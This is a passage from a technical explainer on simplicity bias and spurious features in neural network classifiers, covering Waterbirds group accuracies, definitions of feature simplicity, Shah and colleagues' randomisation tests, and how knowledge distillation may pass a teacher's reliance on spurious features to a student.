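# Simplicity bias and spurious features in neural networks, and how they pass to student models in knowledge distillation

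## Features, spurious features and distillation: the background

Neural networks that classify inputs tend to rely on whichever properties are easiest to extract, even when harder ones predict the answer as well or better. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It does harm when the easy property goes with the right answer in the training data but not where the network is used. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, usually because the teacher is too large or too slow to deploy. If a teacher relies on the wrong property, or has been trained not to, what does the student learn to rely on?

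A feature is a property of the input that a model can extract and use to predict the label, which is the answer the dataset gives for that input. A core feature is related to the label wherever people will use the model, as bill shape is when the task is to tell ducks from sparrows. A spurious feature, such as a pond behind the duck, is related to the label in the training data but not in general. A shortcut is a spurious feature that is also easy to use, though Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) note in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that researchers use the two terms as near synonyms.

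### How a classifier learns, and how people test it

A classifier takes an input, for instance a photograph, and picks one of several classes. A neural network does this in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers (its activations) from the list before it. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, which can take any value. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

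$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the class with the higher logit a probability of about 88%, whether the logits are 2 and 0 or 12 and 10.

Training adjusts the network's weights, which number in the millions. For each training example, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times, normally using a small random batch of examples at each step. Standard training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises only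 the average loss over the training data. Every example counts equally, and the loss doesn't depend on which feature the network used to reach a correct answer.

Developers then test the network on examples it has not seen. They usually get these by randomly splitting one dataset into training and test sets, so every correlation in the training set also appears in the test set. This kind of test can reveal that a network has only memorised its examples, but not that it relies on a spurious feature. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when they moved the shapes, because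 it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the original images, since the moons were smaller. Developers need shifted data, meaning data in which the correlation no longer holds, to tell which rule a network has learned.

Neural networks also rely on spurious features outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the rate of pneumonia at that hospital to make its prediction.

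### Waterbirds

The usual test case for spurious features is an artificial dataset. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Each image is labelled waterbird or landbird. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so the background is a spurious feature of known strength. Label and background together define four groups. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, where the background points to the wrong label. Together they contain 240 of the 4,795 training images.

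Lee and Lee (2023), in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*, used standard training on these images for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They reported accuracy for each group. (Their table puts the bird names on the wrong rows, but the group sizes show which row is which.) For comparison, the last column below is for an imaginary classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water.

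| Group | Training images | ResNet-18 (Lee and Lee) | Background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 98.2% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 58.0% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 33.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 94.4% | 100% |
| Average, groups weighted as in training | | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Average over the test images | | 75.0% | 50.0% |

On data with the training proportions, the network's accuracy is 95.1%, only 0.1 points higher than that of a rule that uses only the background. The minority groups are so small that they barely affect the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so if the network got all of them wrong instead of two in three, the average would drop by only 0.4 points. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, so it doesn't depend on group size. It is 33.8% for the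 network and zero for the background-only rule.

The two averages differ because the test set has different proportions of each group from the training set. According to the counts in *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding such groups without annotations, the test set has 2,255 landbirds on each background and 642 waterbirds on each. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds to measure accuracy on the rare groups reliably, then weighted their average back to the training proportions. Not everyone reweights, so "average accuracy" on Waterbirds can mean either figure.

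A low score on one group could have causes other than the background, since waterbirds are the rarer class and some may be hard to recognise. Comparing groups with the same label gives better evidence of the background's effect. Waterbirds score 60.6 points lower on land than on water, and landbirds score 40.2 points lower on water than on land, although only the background differs systematically within each pair in the test set. Waterbirds on land score worst of all, probably because the background is misleading and also because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training data.

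The 33.8% also comes from one set-up, and worst-group scores vary so much between set-ups that a score means little without a baseline from the same experiment. Lee and Lee had added a few layers to the ResNet-18 to match the size of other models in their comparison, and without those layers the worst group scored 18.6%. Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% from a larger network, ResNet-50, after 300 passes through the data, but 6.7% when they stopped after one. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, got 74.9% from a pretrained ResNet-50 that scored 93.6% overall. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, trained only a new last layer on each of four pretrained networks, and worst-group scores ranged from 20% to 84% across Waterbirds and one other dataset.

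Three other datasets are often used alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled by whether the person's hair is blond, and the spurious feature is gender. About 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, and only 1,387 of its 162,770 images show blond men. CivilComments contains online comments, labeled by whether readers rated them toxic, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity such as a religion or a gender. This version of the dataset comes from *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence.

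The correlation between the spurious feature and the label varies considerably across these datasets. By Lee and Lee's count, 76.2% of the MultiNLI pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of those without one. In CivilComments, 60.9% of toxic comments mention an identity, but so do 39.8% of non-toxic comments, so a classifier that used only identity mentions would do poorly even on its own training data.

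### Distillation

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave distillation its name and its usual form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They started from the fact that a trained network's output contains more than its top answer. A network that recognises a picture of a BMW gives tiny probabilities to "garbage truck" and "carrot", but the first is many times larger than the second, and the difference reflects how the network generalises. The teacher's probabilities over all the answers are called a soft label, and the dataset's single answer for each example is called a hard label. The student trains to reproduce the soft labels on a set of inputs called the transfer data, which may be the original training inputs or others and need no hard labels.

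"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" shows how much information soft labels can carry. In one experiment, the researchers trained a large network on handwritten digits and distilled it into a smaller one, leaving every 3 out of the transfer data. After they raised a single number, the student's bias for the class "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. A student can therefore learn things from its teacher that the transfer data do not show directly, and these may include things its makers do not want.

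The standard loss for the student mixes the two kinds of label. In the form that Lee and Lee use, with the weight written as $a$:

$$L = (1-a)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\, p^{\text{student}}) \;+\; a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}_{T} \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}_{T}\right)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the hard label $y$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$ for teacher probabilities $p$ and student probabilities $q$, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The student trains only on the hard labels at $a = 0$ and only on the teacher's outputs at $a = 1$. The weight matters for spurious features because the hard labels on Waterbirds agree with the background 95% of the time, so any $a$ below 1 exposes the student to that correlation directly.

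The subscript $T$ is the temperature, by which both networks divide their logits before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose a teacher produces logits of 6 for contradiction, 2 for neutral and 0 for entailment on a MultiNLI pair. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002, almost the same as a hard label. At $T = 4$, the value Lee and Lee use, they become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The order is the same, but the gap between the second and third answers now matters in the student's training, as well as the first answer. At $T = 20$ the probabilities are 0.391, 0.320 and 0.289. Hinton and colleagues prove that at very high temperatures, distillation amounts to minimizing the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits, provided each network's logits average zero. After training, the student runs at $T = 1$.

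Raising the temperature also shrinks the gradient of the second term roughly in proportion to $1/T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by $T^2$. At a temperature of 4 this factor is 16, so the teacher has much less influence at the same nominal $a$ in code that omits the factor.

Soft labels could in principle reveal which features a teacher uses. A teacher that relies on the word "never" and one that compares the two sentences may both answer "contradiction", but with different probabilities for the other answers. A debiased teacher has been trained to rely little on a known spurious feature, for example by minimising the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Lee and Lee found that students often lose part of this robustness, although one might expect the teacher's soft labels to pass it on.

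A student can also be trained to match the teacher's intermediate layers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (Mansourian, Ahmadi et al., 2025) points out that final predictions don't show the student these layers, and counts methods that match them among the strongest. The idea goes back to *FitNets* (2014), in which Romero, Ballas and colleagues trained a middle layer of the student to predict the activations of a middle layer of the teacher, with a small extra module to bridge the difference in size. A common loss is the squared distance $\|\phi_{\text{student}}(x) - \phi_{\text{teacher}}(x)\|^2$, where $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations at the chosen layer. Papers call this feature distillation, where "features" means the activations, not properties of the input such as a background. Two networks can give the same outputs for different reasons, so output matching leaves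 the student some freedom in how it computes them. Activation matching leaves less freedom, but it trains the student to copy whatever the layer encodes, which may include a background that the teacher's last layer ignores.

### Simple features and spurious features

In Waterbirds the background is both the easier feature and the spurious one, but these are different properties. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) separates them using coloured handwritten digits. Digit and colour matched in 99% of the training images and varied independently in the test images. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one whose training images had no such match. When the task was to name the colour, with the digit as the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100.0% without the match. Colour is the simpler feature in both tasks, but in the second it is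 also the core feature, so relying on it barely lowers accuracy.

Some definitions nonetheless include simplicity. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes spurious features as "simpler" ones that fail to generalise. This is a poor definition for studying whether simplicity bias causes reliance on spurious features, because it makes the answer partly a matter of wording. The paper's own experiment is a good argument against it. Each image of a handwritten digit had one added pixel whose position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, the simplicity bias of ordinary gradient descent favoured the digit and so protected the network from relying on the pixel. When the pixel was brighter, the same bias favoured the pixel, although it was no more spurious and predicted the training labels no better than before.

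Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Brightening the pixel changed only its availability. Whether a feature is spurious depends on whether its association with the label holds outside the training data, which neither predictivity nor availability determines. A feature that is available to a network may also be hard for a person to see. Geirhos and colleagues cite shortcuts made of high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye.

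## What makes a feature simple

Researchers define "simple" in different ways when they write that networks prefer simple features. Some measure the shape of the boundary between classes, or how many directions in the input a model uses. Others measure how fast the output varies, or how short a program could describe it. Most of these measures apply to a function, meaning a complete rule from inputs to labels. A feature is simple by one of these measures if a function that is simple by the same measure can predict the label from it.

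### Straight boundaries and few directions

A classifier treats an image with a thousand pixels as a point in a space with a thousand coordinates and divides that space into regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the predicted label changes. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) defines a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. In its example, one coordinate needs a single straight cut because each class lies on its own side, while another needs four because the classes alternate in bands along it. Either coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly, but the trained networks used only the first. A related approach counts the hidden units a network needs to compute the classification rule.

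Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that "feature" has no rigorous definition, and they define the bias of a trained model instead. Let $P$ project an input of $d$ coordinates onto $k$ directions, with $k$ much smaller than $d$, and let $P_\perp$ keep everything else. A model $f$ has the bias if, for any two inputs,

$$f(Px_1 + P_\perp x_2) \approx f(x_1),$$

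and if a separate model trained only on $P_\perp x$ is also accurate. In other words, one can replace everything outside a few directions with the contents of another input and the output barely changes, although the replaced part was enough to classify by.

They prove that some networks end up in this state. In their data, the coordinates are independent once the label is fixed. One coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, and at least one other needs several cuts to do so. The network is infinitely wide and has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its initial weights are at a scale that lets the hidden layer learn. If gradient descent with very small steps converges, under some technical conditions the final network depends only on the single-cut coordinate, however many others there are.

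But the two definitions differ even on this data. A banded coordinate is also one direction, so it is as simple as the single-cut coordinate when we count directions. A network that used only a banded coordinate would also meet Morwani and colleagues' definition, even though the banded coordinate is the harder feature. Their definition measures how few input directions a model uses. The number of cuts better explains why one direction might be easier to learn than another.

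### Low frequency

A function has low frequency if its output changes slowly as the input changes. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measure this by evaluating a network on a regular grid of inputs and decomposing the outputs into waves with a Fourier transform. With $\tilde f(k)$ as the size of the wave of frequency $k$, complexity is the average frequency:

$$C(f) = \frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)}$$

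They also use a version with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.

For images, "frequency" also means how quickly brightness changes across the picture. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) split images into coarse, medium and fine detail. They gradually blend one image's detail into another's and record how much the output changes. Their index of simplicity bias is the sensitivity to coarse detail divided by the sensitivity to fine detail. They tested it on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, by making the model's activation functions progressively smoother, which should favour simpler functions. In the ResNet-50 version, the index rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while an older measure meant to capture the same bias, based on how much the output varies along a path between two images, stayed at 0.31 or 0.32.

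The frequency of a function is independent of the frequency of the pattern it detects. For example, a classifier that adds up an image's pixels with alternating plus and minus signs detects a fine checkerboard, the highest-frequency pattern an image can hold. Its output is a linear function of the pixels, with a single flat decision boundary, so as a function it is as simple as one that measures average brightness.

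### Short descriptions and random weights

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, $K(f)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so researchers approximate it by compressing the list of the function's outputs, often with the Lempel–Ziv method, which exploits repeated sequences. Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction gives each program a prior probability that falls exponentially with its length. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) links program length to the size of a neural network's weights. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues use description length to predict which features a network learns.

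Networks may favour functions with short descriptions before any training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested this on a small ReLU network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. Seven bits allow 128 inputs, so each function is a string of 128 answers, and there are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. In fact some appeared again and again, and all of the frequent ones had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. This agrees with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

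$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde K$ is the approximate complexity and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but it allows a simple function to be rare.

The frequencies also fitted a formula under which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, compared with $3 \times 10^{-39}$ if all functions were equally likely. Ten billion samples can reveal a range of only about ten orders of magnitude, so the paper's estimate that probabilities span 39 orders comes from extending this formula to all the functions.

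The steepness of this bias matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, note that the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each one's probability falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about as likely to have low complexity as high. To test whether this balance matters, they weakened the bias in ten-layer networks with tanh activations (an S-shaped function) by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times likelier than the average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the number of complex ones. They then trained both kinds of network to fit 64 of the 128 inputs without error. On the other 64, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse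 when the target function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was very complex.

One referee, in the paper's published *Peer Review File*, objected that nobody uses a network with seven binary inputs. The authors replied that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results, and that the small network can express every function on its inputs and so could easily overfit. This answers the objection about network size well, but the evidence for realistic data is weaker. Test error also rose with the spread of the initial weights on two image datasets, though the networks were fully connected and the researchers had to use a rougher measure of complexity.

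The simplicity bias of random networks also depends on their architecture. Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks compute low-frequency functions at every depth and weight scale they tried, whereas with tanh or sine activations, complexity rises steeply with both. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduce complexity, while multiplying activations together, as attention layers do, increases it. They also built a network parametrised directly by wave sizes, whose random functions look like white noise.

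Training can erase the influence of the initial weights' scale. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer ResNet on small photographs, starting from initial weights of many different scales. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% depending on the scale, although every version fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, accuracy varied by 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned version of gradient descent the difference disappeared. This comparison would not reveal a preference that the architecture produces at every scale.

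### Availability and predictivity

None of these measures takes account of how strongly a feature is present in the input. Hermann and colleagues study this with artificial data in which they can set predictivity and availability separately. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and two hidden numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature:

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_s \\ z_c \end{pmatrix} \Big|\, y \;\sim\; \mathcal N\!\left( \begin{pmatrix} y\mu_s \\ y\mu_c \end{pmatrix}, \begin{pmatrix} 1 & \sigma \\ \sigma & 1 \end{pmatrix} \right)$$

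Each number is centred on $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and the two distributions overlap somewhat. The predictivity $\rho$ is the probability that the number's sign matches the label. A predictivity of 0.9 requires $\mu = 1.28$, and 0.85 requires $\mu = 1.04$. In the main experiments, the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 and $\sigma$ is 0.6.

The network doesn't receive these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

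$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length one. The factor $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification, which represents either a large range of values or many copies of the same information. Amplifying a feature does not make it more informative, since a classifier could cancel the effect by shrinking its weights on that feature. The other way to change availability is nesting: the researchers pass a feature through one or more random tanh layers before adding it to the input, so the network has more to undo.

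To find out what a trained network uses, they give it 900 probe inputs that cover the possible pairs $(z_s, z_c)$ evenly. With its decisions $\hat y_i$ coded as 0 or 1,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

Reliance is $+1$ for a classifier that uses only the shortcut and $-1$ for one that uses only the core feature. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier.

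They subtract the optimal value because even the best classifier uses both features. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the best classifier gives $z_c$ about 2.5 times as much weight as $z_s$, for a reliance of about $-0.67$. A network that used the two equally would have a reliance of 0 and so a shortcut bias of about 0.67. A positive bias therefore means that the network uses the shortcut more than the best classifier does, although it may still use the core feature more than the shortcut.

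When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. The bias grew with network depth when the shortcut had 64 times the core feature's amplification and a predictivity of 0.85. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias. When amplification was equal, networks preferred the less nested feature, meaning the one that had passed through fewer layers.

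The researchers then drew the two features as a circle and a square at random positions in an image, with each shape's colour encoding its number. When the two colours predicted the label equally well, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew, up to five times the original size. At four times the size, the network over-used the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. The same happened with photographs. On Waterbirds images whose background suggested the wrong label, networks identified the bird more accurately if the birds in the training images were larger, or if patches or colour had been removed from the training backgrounds.

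Hermann and colleagues also analyse an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. They calculate how much the learned function changes when one feature's amplification changes slightly. Linear networks turn out to be equally sensitive to both features at any amplification. In ReLU networks, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 - \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2,$$

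so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of $\alpha$ and $\mu$. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 would overtake a core feature at 0.9 with only 1.24 times the amplification. At a predictivity of 0.6 it would need about five times.

The formula gives only the direction of the preference. The difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the derivation approximates the network's behaviour and assumes that the features have little noise. The paper calls the bias inevitable in such networks, which is a strong claim to base on this result, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

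### Where the definitions disagree

Three features show how far the definitions differ: a large but intricate background, a tiny patch that decides the label, and a parity (whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd). Suppose the forest and water backgrounds have the same average brightness and differ only in roughness, measured by the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose also that the patch is one pixel at a fixed position, bright for one class and dark for the other.

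| Definition | Rough or smooth background | One fixed pixel | Parity of seven bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Complex: the boundary is curved | Simple: one piece | Complex: several pieces |
| Directions used | Complex: nearly every pixel matters | Simple: one | Simple: one, the sum of the bits |
| Frequency of the function | Fairly simple: quadratic | Simple: linear | As complex as possible |
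| Length of description | Simple | Simple | Simple |
| Availability | Raised by size, lowered by the extra computation | Depends on brightness | Probably low: no single bit helps |

Whether the background in Waterbirds is simple depends on the definition, but networks do seem to use its fine texture. Hermann and colleagues found that blurring the backgrounds made networks rely more on the bird, so the texture had been making the background more available. Under Chang and colleagues' index, sensitivity to that texture would be a sign of weaker simplicity bias. Removing the background's colour also made networks rely more on the bird. The background therefore contains at least two features, texture and colour, and average colour is simple by every definition in the table.

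The single pixel shows that a feature can be available without covering much of the image. In Hermann and colleagues' set-up, a feature's amplification is the length of the change it makes to the input. Changing one pixel from 0 to 1 makes a change of length 1, and so does changing 40,000 pixels by 0.005 each, because $\sqrt{40{,}000} \times 0.005 = 1$. A bright pixel can therefore have the same amplification as a faint change across most of an image. This fits the earlier experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, in which the network relied on the added pixel over the digit only when the pixel was bright enough.

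The feature's simplicity ranking changes if the bright pixel can appear anywhere in the image. The rule becomes "is any pixel this bright?", which depends on every direction in the input and can need a separate flat piece of boundary for each possible position. But the rule's description is slightly shorter because it leaves out the pixel's position, which takes about 16 bits to specify in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

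A one-line program can compute parity by adding up the bits and checking whether the total is odd. The answer depends only on that total, so parity uses a single direction. No single cut can separate the classes, though seven parallel ones can. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, which makes parity the highest-frequency function on seven bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that their measures of complexity correlate across random functions but do not all capture the same regularities, and parity is an extreme case. Writing it as a list of alternatives joined by "or" takes 64 of them, the most that any function of seven bits can need. Another of their measures adds the fraction of single-bit flips that change the output to the fraction of two-bit flips that do. Parity scores $1 + 0$ and a random function scores about $0.5 + 0.5$, so their totals are about the same. Teney and colleagues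 class modular arithmetic, of which parity is the simplest case, as a complex function, and offer it as a reason to build networks without the usual bias.

The claim that networks prefer simple features means something different under each definition of "simple". If a simple feature is one that a short program can compute, parity should be easy for networks to learn, but if it is one with low frequency, parity should be hard. Whether a feature is simple also depends on whether it is measured at the input or in a later layer. Roughness, for example, is a nonlinear function of the pixels, but a pretrained network may already compute it in one of its layers. A new last layer trained on top could then use it with a single linear boundary.

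### Whether any definition is circular

Hermann and colleagues describe availability as the factors that make a model more likely to use a feature than its predictivity would justify. Taken literally, this makes it true by definition that networks over-use available features. Part of their work on photographs has this problem. They observe that networks rely on the Waterbirds background more than an optimal classifier would, and conclude that the background must be more available.

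Their controlled experiments avoid circularity because they set amplification, nesting and size before training, so the predicted preference could have failed to appear, and in linear networks it largely did not appear. They also cite an earlier finding that, when two features are equally predictive, networks usually favour the one that was easier to read out linearly before training. That measure depends on the untrained network, but not on what the network later learns.

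Researchers can calculate a function's number of linear pieces, its frequency and its description length without training a network, so using these measures to explain which features a network learns first is not circular. The explanation is circular if a researcher calls a feature simple because the network learned it first.

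## How far the preference goes in trained networks

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues made the first strong claim about the size of the preference. They argued that simplicity bias can be so extreme that a network uses only the simplest feature, and its output stays the same when all the others change, even if each of the others also predicts the label perfectly.

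### Data with a known simplest feature

Their artificial data build on the single-cut and banded coordinates described earlier. In the single-cut kind, which they call linear, one class takes values from 0.1 to 1 and the other from −1 to −0.1. They call a coordinate with $k$ bands a $k$-slab. They also use a noisy linear coordinate, in which a fraction $p$ of the examples fall between −0.1 and 0.1 regardless of class. A classifier can only guess on those examples, so its best accuracy using this coordinate alone is $1 - p/2$.

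The main datasets have 50 coordinates. One dataset has one linear coordinate and 49 five-slab coordinates, and another has one five-slab coordinate and 49 seven-slab coordinates. Any one coordinate is enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers rotate the data at random before training, so no network input corresponds to a single feature.

They also made a dataset of images, MNIST-CIFAR, by placing a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection above a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class, the digit is 0 and the photograph shows a car. In the other, the digit is 1 and the photograph shows a truck. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, scored 95.4% on the photographs alone.

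### The randomisation test

To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replace the value of one feature in each test example with its value from another example chosen at random. The label and everything else stay the same, so the replaced feature no longer predicts the label. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depended entirely on that feature. If accuracy does not change, it did not depend on that feature. They also compare the logits before and after the replacement, because a feature can shift the logits without changing any predictions.

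Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all depended on the simplest coordinate alone. Shuffling it reduced their AUC, which measures how reliably a network ranks one class above the other, to about 0.5, the level of random guessing. Shuffling the other 49 coordinates left the AUC at a perfect 1.00 and hardly changed the logits. On MNIST-CIFAR, four large image networks had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 with shuffled digits and 1.00 with shuffled photographs. The pattern held for other pairs of classes, for 249 complex coordinates against one simple one, and for several optimisers, activation functions and scales of initial weights.

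In another experiment, the researchers took a network that already solved the task using seven-slab coordinates and trained it on data that also had a linear coordinate. The network came to rely on the linear coordinate too, but still depended partly on the slabs. When training started from weights halfway between this network's and a random network's, the trained network used only the linear coordinate. Starting from a network that already uses complex features therefore weakens the bias, but training can still make a network stop using them.

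Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simpler dataset with one linear coordinate, one three-slab coordinate and $d-2$ coordinates of pure noise. Under certain assumptions about its size and initial weights, a network with one hidden layer ends up with weights on the linear coordinate roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab coordinate. The theorem describes the network after a number of training steps that does not grow with $d$, so the network might still learn to use the slab coordinate with much longer training.

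### When the simple feature is the worse one

A network that relies on the simpler of two perfect features loses no accuracy on data like the training data. To test whether the bias could reduce ordinary test accuracy, Shah and colleagues combined a noisy linear coordinate, which allows at most 95% accuracy, with 49 seven-slab coordinates that each allow 100%. They trained networks of six sizes and chose the best of 180 training settings for each. All six scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the noisy coordinate. Networks of the same sizes trained without that coordinate learned the slabs and scored about 100%.

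The networks classified 98.4% to 99.9% of their training examples correctly, which is more than they could have done using the noisy coordinate alone. Since they did not use the slabs, they must have memorised many of the examples where that coordinate did not help.

Ensembling, or averaging the outputs of several networks, did not solve the problem. With a noisier linear coordinate that allowed 75% accuracy, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%, because every member used that coordinate and made the same mistakes. Ensembles did help when all the coordinates had five slabs. Individual networks trained on a small sample scored about 75%, and an ensemble of ten scored about 20 points higher because its members had learned different coordinates.

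The evidence on adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, is weaker. Shah and colleagues used data with ten five-slab coordinates and ten seven-slab ones, with wider gaps between bands in the seven-slab ones. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand alterations of length 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the five-slab coordinates. The best trained networks withstood 0.25 and ignored the seven-slab coordinates. When the researchers trained against alterations of 0.30 or more, the networks learned nothing and scored 50%. This is a failure of optimisation, so it is little evidence of which features the networks would prefer. On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from about zero to between 98% and 99%, but the networks still did not use the photographs. Using the photographs could have improved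 accuracy only slightly, because the digit alone was enough to reach that score.

### Low-dimensional dependence in photographs

Morwani and colleagues, who define the bias as dependence on a few directions of the input, looked for a similar pattern in more realistic images. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to turn each image into 2,048 numbers, and trained only a small network with one hidden layer on those numbers. They kept the few directions that the hidden layer weighted most and replaced the others as in their definition. They then trained a second network using only those other directions.

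Imagenette, in the table below, is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. The two-class version contains only tench (a fish) and English springers (a dog breed).

| Dataset | Directions kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with the rest replaced | Second network, trained on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 71.9% |
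| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 89.9% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |

The results show clearly that the first networks left a lot of useful information unused, but they are weaker evidence that the networks preferred simple features. A linear classifier for two classes depends on one direction whatever it has learned, and that direction can be a weighted sum of many features. The three directions in Waterbirds may mix bird and background. The accuracies can't show whether they do, because Morwani and colleagues weighted the groups as in training, where bird and background nearly always agree. The pretrained network had already turned many complicated properties of the pixels into single directions, so a single direction can represent a complicated feature.

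The networks' dependence on a low-dimensional part of the input was also only approximate. Replacing the rest of the input usually left the answers unchanged, but it changed the logits by 25% to 39% on average.

### Encoded, influential and decisive features

Saying that a network ignores a feature can mean that the network doesn't encode it, that it doesn't influence the output, or that it doesn't decide the output. A network encodes a feature if the feature can be recovered from its activations, usually by a small classifier, called a probe, trained on them. A feature influences the output if changing it in the input changes the logits. It decides the output if the network gives the answer that feature indicates even when other features indicate a different one.

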